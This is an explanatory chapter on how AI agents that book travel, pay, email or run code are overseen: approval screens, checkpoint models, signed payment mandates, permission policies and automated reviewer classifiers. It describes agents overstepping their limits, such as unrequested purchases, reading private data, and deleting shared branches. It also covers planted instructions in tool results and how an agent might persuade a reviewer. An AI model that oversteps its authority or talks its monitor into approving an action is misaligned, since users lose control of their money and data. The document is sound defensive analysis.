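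A refusal can be ambiguous as well. One interviewee rejected several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and tried another approach. He could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. If the consultant rejects a $590 flight, she may dislike that flight, or she may have decided not to travel. An approval screen with a single "deny" button records the same answer in both cases, so the agent may keep looking for flights after she has decided not to travel.

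### When to ask during a long task

An approval at the end of a long task can come too late to save much work. If the agent misread the travel date in its first step, the consultant will reject the flight it proposes, and the agent will have to repeat the whole search. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model that places earlier checks so that the task takes as little time as possible.

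The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result looked wrong, the participants usually checked the steps one at a time from the beginning until they found the error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the later steps. In the model, each of these activities takes a set time and each step has a probability of success.

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

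T(i, j) = c_j + P(i, j) · V(j) + Σ F(i, m) · [D(i, m) + e_m + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and

- c_j is the time the user needs to confirm the result at step j.
- P(i, j) is the probability that all the steps from i + 1 to j are correct, found by multiplying their individual probabilities of success.
- V(j) is the expected time from step j onwards if the next check comes at the best possible place.
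- F(i, m) is the probability that step m is the first wrong one.
- D(i, m) is the time the user needs to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m.
- e_m is the time the user needs to explain the correction.
- R(m, j) is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j.

If the result at step j is correct, the task continues from there. If it is wrong, the user finds the first error at step m, corrects it and waits for the agent to redo the work. The last verified step is then m − 1, so the formula ends with V(m − 1).

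A program can work backwards from the final step, where there is always a check, and choose the best next check for each starting point. In a five-step example, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time, the third 90%, and the last two 85%. Every check, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time. A user who has verified step 1 should check next after steps 2, 3 and 5.

Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

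Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents in three kinds of task: filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Each also had one extra trial without an error, so that they could not assume every trial contained one.

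Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or by 13.54%, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because participants had only the latest steps to consider. Participants did not try a simpler schedule, such as one check halfway through, so the time saved may come from checking earlier at all rather than from where the model placed the checks.

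Almost all the benefit of intermediate checks came when the agent made its mistake early. The checks reduced the time taken by about 29% for errors near the beginning and about 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for errors near the end.

Zhou and colleagues wanted to catch errors early and save the user time, whereas a checkpoint before a binding action has to stop that action even if the check slows the task. Their formula assumes that redoing a wrong step takes only time. This works for an item in a shopping cart, but buying a second ticket does not recover the price of a nonrefundable first one. A high estimated accuracy could also lead the model to skip a check just before a purchase. The paper leaves to future work losses other than time and checks that would be mandatory for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

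The consultant's agent could use both kinds of check. It could show her a shortlist of flights early, so she could catch a wrong date before it searched for hotels, and then ask for her approval before buying anything. Only the purchase approval would need to be mandatory.

### What consumer agents ask before they buy or send

Users of ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI product, can delegate tasks to an agent with its own browser, which runs in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent will ask for confirmation in the chat before it confirms a booking, makes a payment or takes another action that could be hard to reverse or create a financial or legal commitment. Permission to visit a website does not replace this confirmation, so a user can let the agent use an airline's site without approving a purchase there.

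OpenAI says it designed ChatGPT to request these confirmations, but it does not say whether software outside the model enforces them. This matters because Operator, its earlier browser agent, had a similar rule and still bought Fowler's eggs without asking.

The rules are looser for apps that a user connects to ChatGPT, such as an email account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending a message and making a purchase among the actions that may need additional review. With the "Always ask" setting, the user approves every action. With "Allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT takes the actions it considers low-risk and may ask about or refuse the others. Some apps also offer "Allow all actions", which removes the additional prompts for supported actions.

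Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases, financial transactions and permanent deletions among the actions that the browser agent may not take in any mode. The consultant would have to buy the flight herself, which gives her full control over the purchase but leaves her with part of the errand.

Sending a message is not on that list. In the newer version of Claude in Chrome's side panel, Claude asks the user before each action in manual mode, though the user can also allow everything on a website at once. In the default automatic mode, Claude reviews each action for safety and asks only when needed. A third mode skips approvals. Anthropic advises users to watch closely, or to consider returning to manual mode, when a task involves money or messages sent in their name.

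The French company Mistral has a stricter rule for messages. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* states that its agent, also called Work, asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. That would cover the consultant's email, but also every draft and calendar entry the agent saved for her.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have stronger safeguards for the consultant's purchase than for her email, even though she can get a refund for the flight and cannot take back the email. If she chose "Allow all actions" for her mail account weeks before the trip, ChatGPT may send the client a wrong arrival time under that permission.

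## The view that authority should be granted in advance

"Allow all actions" grants authority in advance but sets no limits on it. Some designers would still grant authority in advance, but with limits. Before the agent starts work, the consultant would sign a mandate that specifies a price ceiling, a list of airlines and an expiry time. Software would refuse any purchase outside those terms and allow the rest without asking her.

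An agent that has to ask before every purchase saves its user little work, because she must read each proposal and be available when it arrives. Some purchases also have to be made before she can respond. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, in September 2025. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a person who wants two concert tickets near the stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The tickets may sell out before she sees an approval prompt, and if she has to watch her phone for it, she might as well buy them herself.

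Software can also apply a limit as strictly to the hundredth purchase as to the first, while many people admit to skimming approval prompts. If a hidden instruction takes over the agent, a single-use mandate for $600 caps the loss at $600, whereas a saved card exposes the consultant's whole credit limit.

Other companies can also verify a signed limit. An airline and a bank, for example, can check a signed mandate before the sale and produce it later in a dispute. If a user only clicks "approve" in a chat window, the only record may be held by the company that runs the agent.

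### What the user and the merchant sign

AP2 relies on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, anyone with the matching public key can verify it, and changing the signed document invalidates the signature.

AP2 splits the user's authority into two mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much it pays, to whom and from which card, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either mandate can be "open", meaning it sets limits, or "closed", meaning it covers one specific purchase.

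If the consultant is present when her agent buys the flight, the purchase takes six steps:

1. The agent assembles a basket with the airline, which signs a checkout containing the flight and the price.
2. The agent chooses a payment method from her credential provider, the company that supplies her card details for the purchase.
3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model controls, displays the purchase. She confirms it, for example with a fingerprint, and her key signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate.
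4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a token that stands in for the card.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the airline. The airline compares the mandate with the current basket and starts the payment.
6. The airline's payment processor verifies that the payment mandate belongs to this checkout, and signed receipts go back to the agent.

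Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout that the airline signed. If the airline changes the fare afterwards, the hashes no longer match and the purchase fails.

The card network may also receive the payment mandate, which contains the payee, the amount, the payment method and the hash, but no list of items. The network can therefore check the amount but not whether the fare is refundable. The airline is responsible for checking the contents of the basket, although it profits from the sale. AP2's technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, reduces this problem by requiring every check to run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses a language model for other work, and by setting out how someone can repeat the checks on the signed documents in a dispute.

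The signature may not prove that the consultant approved the purchase, because AP2 also permits the agent's provider to sign with its own key in place of the user's. The airline then has the provider's word that she approved it, and the provider may be the company she later has a dispute with.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have a rival standard called the Agentic Commerce Protocol. *The Next AI Frontier*, an October 2025 briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, groups it with systems that store card details or replace them with tokens, and pass on only the approved information the agent needs to complete a purchase. Keeping the card number from the agent limits what a thief could steal, but does not by itself record what the user wanted.

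### What changes when the user is away

When the user is present, a purchase works much like the approval screen in the previous section, with signatures added. The designers are mainly interested in purchases made in her absence. For these, the agent must first tell her what it understands it should buy. She approves those terms on the trusted surface and signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both contain the agent's public key, so another agent could not use copies of them.

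She does not need to be present after that. When the agent finds a suitable flight, the airline signs a checkout as before, but the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends each one with the open mandate she signed. The airline checks the basket against her limits, and the credential provider checks the payment. Each receives only the limits it needs for its check.

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. A sample mandate in the documentation for buying limited-edition sneakers lasts one hour. If a merchant or credential provider cannot tell whether a purchase meets the limits, it can return an "unresolved_constraint" error, which brings the user back to approve the purchase herself.

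The agent could also try to use one mandate twice, perhaps because the first airline did not reply. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a signed rejection of the previous one. This rule relies partly on the agent to comply, since one airline cannot see what the agent has bought from another. The credential provider is better placed to enforce the rule because both payments would draw on the card it supplies.

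These protections apply only to purchases from merchants that have adopted the standard. UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol for online checkouts, activates AP2 mandates only when both the merchant and the agent's platform declare support for them.

### The mandate for the $600 flight

The consultant wants a refundable flight under $600. AP2 can express only some of that in its standard limits.

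| What she wants | Limit in the mandate | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| An airline she trusts | A list of allowed merchants | The airline |
| One ticket for a suitable flight | A list of acceptable items, with a quantity of one | The airline |
| A fare under $600 | An amount range ending at $599.99 | The credential provider |
| Payment from her business card | An allowed payment method | The credential provider |
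| A refund if she cancels | No standard limit | Nobody |
| A bearable departure time | No standard limit | Nobody |

Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing, which covers AP2's first version, lists refundability among the terms a user could set. Version 0.2 defines limits on merchants, items, payees, payment methods, amounts, budgets, dates and repeated use, but none on refunds. The merchant's signed checkout can include refund terms, as the sneaker sample does with "30-day returns". Those terms would then be in the evidence, but no standard check tests them before the sale.

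A designer can deal with this by defining a new limit, with a name, a data format and a rule for evaluating it, but the airline then has to support it too. Another way is to use the list of acceptable items. If the airline uses separate identifiers for refundable and nonrefundable fares, the agent can search first and put only refundable ones on the list that she signs.

AP2 tests the basket by pairing its contents with her requirements. Let *q* be the number of items she requires and *b* the number in the basket. Let *m* be the largest number of pairs that software can form between a requirement and an acceptable item without using either twice. The basket passes only if *m* = *q* = *b*. Suppose she requires one ticket and lists two refundable fares, A and B:

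| Basket | *m* | *q* | *b* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare A | 1 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| Fares A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 | Fails |
| Fare A and travel insurance | 1 | 1 | 2 | Fails |
| A nonrefundable fare | 0 | 1 | 1 | Fails |

The test is stricter than a budget. If the only limit were a $600 budget, an agent could add $15 of insurance to a $580 fare, but under this mandate the airline has to reject the basket. If fare A rises to $640 overnight, the basket still passes the airline's test, so the credential provider has to reject the payment.

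The mandate also blocks the $610 flight at the perfect hour, and it allows the $590 flight at five in the morning if she listed it without noticing the departure time. If the mandate specified only a budget and a list of airlines, the agent could choose that flight even if she had never seen it.

A legal alert on Mondaq gives a harder example. An agent books a connecting flight that meets all of the user's specifications but leaves her only an hour between flights to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. But no one wrote that condition down, so a mandate check would have passed the ticket, and the merchant could use the signed mandate against her.

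### European and card-network rules on agents' payments

EU law makes it difficult to approve a payment before knowing its details. Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which sets technical standards for payment authentication, requires the bank to show a customer the amount and the payee when she authenticates an online payment. The authentication code is valid only for that amount and payee. Payment companies call this "dynamic linking".

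A closed mandate contains an exact amount and payee, but an open one may contain a ceiling of €600 and a list of four airlines. The customer's signature on the open mandate cannot produce a code for a payment that does not exist yet. The regulation exempts some payments, including small ones and those to payees she has put on a trusted list with her bank. Otherwise, a European bank may have to ask her to authenticate the payment once the agent has found a flight. AP2 allows the bank to do this, but a customer who signed a mandate in the evening could still wake up to an unanswered prompt and no ticket.

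Card networks have taken a different approach by regulating the companies that run the agents. According to Mondaq, Visa and Mastercard have issued new rules or guidance on purchases by agents. Visa requires a company that lets users place orders through agents to register with the network. The company must authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match the authority the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. A company that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but a customer can still sue it for exceeding her instructions.

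Merchants also need to know which agent they are dealing with, or their fraud controls may block it as a bot. Mastercard uses a token that ties one agent to one customer's account and mandate, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Visa issues credentials that banks can verify when they authorise the payment.

Payment networks built for ordinary shopping are better suited to a single purchase, such as a flight, than to many tiny ones. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, that Mastercard's system authorises each payment separately, which adds overhead when an agent buys data or computing time in small amounts. Blockchain systems can set an allowance once and have the ledger reject any transfer above it. Some use a programmable wallet that checks rate limits and total spending before each transaction. These limits are easy to enforce,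 but like a card budget, they don't establish that the purchase was the right one.

### Who bears the loss in the United States

If the agent buys the wrong ticket, the consultant's position depends on how she paid. Mondaq sets out the rules for three groups of payments.

| Payment | Governing law | When the payment binds the customer | What she can argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's bank account, including by debit card | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | She gave the agent her credentials, even if it exceeded her instructions | She had told the bank that the agent's authority was over |
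| Consumer credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | She did not accept the goods or services, or the merchant did not deliver them as agreed |
| Business payment order, or any wire transfer | Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | The bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The bank did not follow the procedure |

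An agent has apparent authority when others reasonably believe, based on how the person it acts for has behaved, that it has permission to act. A customer who saves her card with an agent and sends it shopping may have given it apparent authority, regardless of what she told it in private.

The limits on a customer's losses, which Davis Wright Tremaine puts at typically $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, cover only unauthorised payments. They therefore do not apply if the law treats the agent's purchase as authorised.

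A credit card still gives her the best chance of getting her money back, because she can dispute charges for goods or services that were not delivered as agreed. The card issuer must investigate and credit her account if the dispute succeeds, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. A dispute would help if the airline sold a refundable ticket and then refused the refund, but it would help less if the agent chose a nonrefundable fare that the airline had described correctly, because the airline supplied what the agent ordered.

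She may have a better claim against the company that runs the agent. According to Mondaq, the law on how losses are divided between customers and banks is largely settled, but the law on how they are divided between customers and these companies is not. American statutes leave that second question to common-law principles, and a court would have to consider what the user told the agent, what the agent understood and what records exist.

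A signed mandate could decide such a case for or against the customer. If the consultant's mandate required a refundable fare and the agent bought another kind, she has evidence that the agent exceeded its authority. If the mandate set only a budget, it is evidence that the agent did what it was allowed to do. Merchants also need this evidence because they may lose a disputed payment if they cannot show that the customer authorised it.

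Kiplinger's consumer advice quotes Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, as saying that banks treat an agent's purchases as the customer's responsibility. He names American Express as the only credit card provider that offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI. Painter has a commercial interest in the problem because Nametag sells identity checks. One of his suggestions is to give the agent a separate account with a small balance. This requires no lawyer, and the bank will enforce the limit even if merchants don't support AP2, provided the account does not allow overdrafts.

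### Rules that people set for themselves

A payment mandate cannot stop an agent from sending the client a wrong arrival time. The nearest equivalent for emails, deletions and access to private data is a standing rule that the user sets before the agent begins.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

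Yan compared three ways of deciding whether an agent may act. One group approved or denied every action. A second ruled only on the actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent deciding |
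|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 seconds |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 seconds |

The people who set rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Setting rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time when the time spent writing the rules was included.

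Most participants had not really decided anything in advance. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules prompted participants about 199 cases of overreach, and they approved 133 (66.8%). People who had to approve every action approved only 40.3% of the same kinds of overreach. The "allow" rules let through 15 cases.

The private-data results are the most telling because none of the day's goals required private data. Choosing "never" would have blocked all the overreach in that category without interfering with any of those goals, but only 10 of 35 people chose it, and 23 chose "ask". Their choice is understandable because they did not know what would happen that day, but anyone who writes a standing rule also has to do so without knowing what will happen.

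Some of the "overreach" may have been welcome. All 31 people in the rules group who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, as did most people in the other groups. Yan counted it as overreach because the user had not requested it, but many users would probably be glad of it. Before the simulated day, participants had also answered questions about some of the same actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later received a prompt because of an "ask" rule. They approved the action in 24 of those cases, which is harder to explain as welcome overreach.

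The study does not show why people who set rules approved more. They saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask". Yan also added participants to that group after the random assignment ended, though the result was similar for the first 94 participants. No participant risked real money or private data. The four categories were also very broad, so a single rule about spending could not let the agent pay for an airport ride but stop it from buying a lounge pass.

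The "never" rules blocked all 31 cases of overreach they covered, but they also blocked 11 actions the user needed. A more specific rule might have blocked the overreach and allowed those actions, so the study is stronger evidence against broad categories than against granting authority in advance.

Standing rules also depend on software that can identify which actions they cover. Yan built a program that uses a language model to categorize tools by their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation with "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The program categorizes each tool rather than each call, so it would put the refundable and the nonrefundable fare in the same category.

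### Building narrower permissions from everyday decisions

Few people will write detailed rules, but they do make decisions when an agent asks. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents Conleash, a system that turns each decision into a limited permission. Of the 16 people recruited for its user study, 13 said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. An ordinary "Always Allow" button lets the agent use a tool for anything. Conleash is designed on the assumption that people will click the button anyway, so it narrows what the click permits.

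The system describes each tool call by four properties, written as φ = ⟨l_i, l_o, τ, E⟩:

- l_i is where the information comes from, such as one folder.
- l_o is where it goes, such as one email address.
- τ is how sensitive it is.
- E is the set of effects, such as reading, sending or deleting.

Each of the four properties is ordered from narrow to broad. A new call goes through without a prompt if it is no broader than an earlier permission on any of them. Otherwise, the user has to decide again. The user can also set prohibitions in ordinary language, and these override every permission.

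For example, suppose the consultant's agent is about to email her client a brochure from her sales folder. Conleash could let her allow only this email, any file from that folder to that client, or something broader. If she chooses the folder and the client, Conleash won't prompt her for the next brochure, but it will prompt her before the agent sends a bank statement from another folder, even though the email tool and recipient are the same.

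Participants readily used these limited permissions, choosing "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary interface. Conleash let 41.9% of tool calls through under permissions they had already given. It correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions they wrote, and the three failures came from vague instructions such as "don't touch my photos".

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 work sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls, and identified 291 calls that went beyond what the developer had already permitted. Conleash flagged 278 of them, while an ordinary "Always Allow" would have flagged none. The comparison favours Conleash, because the researchers judged which calls went too far by the same four properties that the system uses. The developers were also doing software work, where a folder is a natural boundary, and an AI agent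 that books travel has few boundaries as clear.

Conleash cannot yet express time limits such as "allow for today" or distinguish colleagues from outsiders when it checks a list of meeting guests. It also relies on a language model to fill in the four properties, so a mistake by the model can produce the wrong decision. And it would not have caught the consultant's wrong arrival time, because an email to the right client from the right folder stays within her permission whatever time it gives.

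### Limits taken from the request itself

A consultant in a hurry may not want to sign a mandate or build up permissions, so software could instead derive the agent's limits from the request she has just typed. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, call the result an intent certificate, a short-lived record on the server that lists the kinds of action the request justifies, the items the agent may touch, the largest effect it may have and the time when its authority ends.

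The certificate can only reduce what the agent may already do. If *u* is the user's request and *a* is the application, the rule is P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a), meaning that the permissions for this session are never broader than the application's standing permissions. A certificate counts only if it passes five tests:

- Its hash matches the current request.
- It belongs to this user and session.
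- It refers to the current versions of the policy and the tools.
- It has not expired.
- Nobody has revoked it.

The software first hides every tool the request does not require. It then compares each proposed call with the certificate's limits. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, a proposed call for 2,350 fails even though it uses the correct tool. Depending on the risk, the software may refuse a call, ask for clarification, save a draft, run a preliminary check, ask for confirmation or carry out the call.

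Only the user's own message can create authority, not text in a web page or an attachment, so an instruction hidden in a hotel listing would not add a suite to the certificate. A request with several stages gets several certificates. For "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", the first certificate allows only reading, and the software issues another for deletion after the user has chosen a record.

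The weak point is the interpretation of the request, because a language model may produce a certificate that is too broad, and the agent can then do more than the user wanted while passing every check. Zhu and Wang measured this in 306 trials with real language models. No unsafe action took effect, but in 9% to 27% of the trials that contained an attack or a mismatch, the system accepted an unsafe proposal as a draft. In a later analysis of the same trials, stricter processing of the certificates removed those drafts but made the system much less useful.

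No unsafe actions were completed, partly because the underlying system already turned risky actions into drafts. In a separate test of 176 scripted tasks, no unsafe action took effect even without certificates. When added, the certificates hid unneeded tools and rejected proposals that did not fit the request. The researchers wrote all the tasks and correct answers themselves, so the error rates could differ considerably in ordinary use.

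For the consultant, a certificate would include "refundable", "under $600" and the client's name, because she typed them, but it could not include her dislike of early flights. Unlike a signed mandate, it also would not prove to the airline what she approved, because she may never have seen how the software interpreted her words.

### Does a budget approve every choice within it?

The main objection to granting authority in advance is that approving a budget does not mean approving every choice within it, as in PYMNTS's example of the vacation shopper. Mondaq's legal alert makes the more general point that nobody can specify every contingency in advance. Zhang and colleagues call this "misuse under valid authorization" and treat it as an unsolved technical problem.

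Supporters can reply that the consultant should sign a narrower mandate. AP2's item test already rules out added insurance, and it does not let an agent split one mandate across several checkouts. A refund requirement could rule out nonrefundable fares. Each addition takes her some time, though, and she has to think of the problem first. She knows that she hates early departures and can exclude them, but if she has never had to recheck her bags during a one-hour connection, she may not think to exclude that.

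Another reply is to refer doubtful purchases to the user. According to PYMNTS, the Legal Context Protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. Mondaq recommends the same for unusual merchants, atypical amounts and new payment methods. It also suggests that the agent's software analyse a merchant's terms and warn the user about unfavourable ones before the agent buys.

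Referral works well for surprises that software can recognise. If Sebastian Heyneman's agent had needed permission for large commitments, it would have had to ask him about the 24,000-franc sponsorship. The five o'clock flight would not stand out, because its price is normal and the airline is familiar. An agent could refer more purchases to the user, but it would then ask about nearly every one, which the mandate was meant to avoid. Mondaq acknowledges the same trade-off with merchants' terms, since making the user review them before each purchase would reduce the risk more effectively but make the product less attractive.

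The remaining reply is to keep records, which can establish who decided what but do not prevent a bad purchase. According to PYMNTS, the Legal Context Protocol logs both a merchant's terms and the agent's acceptance of them. Luitel (2026) explains why separate records are not enough in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has an order from her account, the agent's provider has her instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

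Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number, which every company involved would store with its own record. The agent's provider would turn the request into limits, show them to the user for approval and sign them together with the reference number. The record would also serve as a checkpoint because the retailer would check those limits at checkout. A ban on buying would stop the sale even if the agent had a valid login. AP2 provides some of these links, but it does not specify who bears a loss or how long each company must keep its evidence.

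American law may soon require part of this. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on July 21, 2026, and it had not become law when Luitel wrote about it on August 24. The bill defines a "custodial user agent" as one that a user has authorised to act for them in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. Such agents would generally have to keep real-time records of their actions. The bill would also direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. But it does not expressly require companies to connect their records. The consultant's agent would have to record that it bought the ticket, but the airline and her card issuer could still keep records that nobody can match to her instruction.

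## The view that an automated reviewer should decide

A mandate can only exclude problems that someone thought of in advance, and an approval screen needs a person to respond to it. Some designers try to avoid both limits by letting a second language model decide. Just before each risky action runs, this reviewer compares it with what the user asked for. The user is consulted only if the reviewer and the agent cannot resolve a problem.

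An automated reviewer does not tire, and like a mandate, it could have refused the Davos sponsorship while Sebastian Heyneman slept. It can also handle cases that no rule covers, which a mandate cannot. If the consultant's agent adds lounge access to her ticket, for example, the reviewer can object that she asked only for a flight.

Supporters add that frequent prompts drive people to switch the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff using its coding agent, Codex, had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions in Claude Code started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

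For those users, the alternative to an automated reviewer is no review at all. The argument is weaker for the consultant, who would face two questions per trip and might well read both.

Trębacz and colleagues also argue for separating the job of carrying out a task from the job of approving actions. An agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run, so its developers can test and improve it on that decision alone.

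### Which actions reach the reviewer in auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode sorts each action into one of three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and the user's own rules.** Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, run at once. So do actions that the user's settings already allow.
2. **Edits inside the project folder.** These also run at once, because a developer can inspect and reverse them later.
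3. **Everything else.** Most other actions, such as shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and calls to outside services, go to the classifier, a model that decides whether to block them.

Auto mode suspends broad permissions, such as one allowing every shell command, because they would let the user bypass the classifier entirely. Narrow permissions, such as one to run a project's tests, stay in force. Rules that forbid an action or require a prompt also apply before the classifier.

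The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick one-word answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If an action is flagged, the classifier reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. The second stage clears most of the false alarms but also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. Anthropic chose this design because reasoning about every action would cost too much.

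The classifier has to judge what an action would do, however the agent has worded it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. It checks the action against a list of things to block, then against a list of exceptions, and finally against what the user asked for. The default block list covers irreversible deletion, sending private data to outsiders and, in Anthropic's current documentation, merging a code change that no person has approved.

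### Why the reviewer does not read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes everything the agent wrote in its own words, because the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision. For instance, the agent might write that "the user implicitly approved this earlier" when the user had not.

Claude Code also withholds the results of tool calls from the classifier, since hidden instructions arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website, and the agent obeys. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the transfer because the user did not ask for it. A separate filter scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent before it reads the results.

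Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

With the results removed, the classifier's input shows that the consultant's agent tried to buy a ticket but not whether the airline issued one, so the classifier cannot check whether the arrival time in her email is true.

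Anthropic has since restored some facts to the classifier, taking them from software rather than from the agent. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work and passes the result to the classifier. Developers can also attach a note to a tool's result for the classifier to read. A travel company could use this to report that a ticket exists.

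### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal instead of a result, and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The task continues, so the agent can usually recover from a mistaken refusal with one retry.

Auto mode pauses after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions herself. If she approves the action shown, auto mode resumes. If the classifier fails to return a usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

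Some runs have no user to ask, such as a job that starts overnight on a server. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now blocks the action and lets the agent continue. A few false alarms therefore no longer end a long job, but an agent pursuing a forbidden result gets more attempts, and a reviewer that sometimes makes mistakes may eventually let one through.

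### "Clean up old branches"

One case in Anthropic's log of internal incidents began with a request to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by matching their names to a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

In auto mode, the listing would run without review because it changes nothing. The deletion is neither a read-only action nor a file edit, so it goes to the classifier unless the user has a rule that covers it. The classifier receives the user's four words and the delete command, but not the list of branches or the agent's reasons for considering them old.

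Anthropic says the classifier would block this command. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. The agent could then ask her which branches she meant.

Her answer has to be specific. If she writes "you can delete branches", the block should stay, because she has named a kind of action but no target. "Delete login-test and old-menu from the server" names both, so the classifier can allow the deletion. Her approval covers only those two branches, so the agent needs new approval to delete a third an hour later, unless she said the permission was standing.

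### From research preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on March 24 as a research preview for Team plan customers. The general release followed on July 10. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported the change the same day. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some received a prompt suggesting they switch.

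In recent versions of Claude Code, auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, except for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for health-privacy law, which start in manual mode. On October 22 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Many users of those apps are not programmers, and they have no version history that can undo a sent email.

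GitHub made a more cautious version generally available in its Copilot coding tools on October 26. According to Thomas's *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*, a model approves requests that it classifies as clearly safe, and all others, including doubtful ones, wait for a person. Copilot's users will face more questions than users of auto mode.

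### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in certain folders and run commands without asking. To do anything beyond that, such as reach a blocked website, it has to request permission. Auto-review sends that request to a separate agent instead of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Without the reviewer, the other 720 would each have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

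OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for developers, describes a reviewer that receives more information than Anthropic's does.

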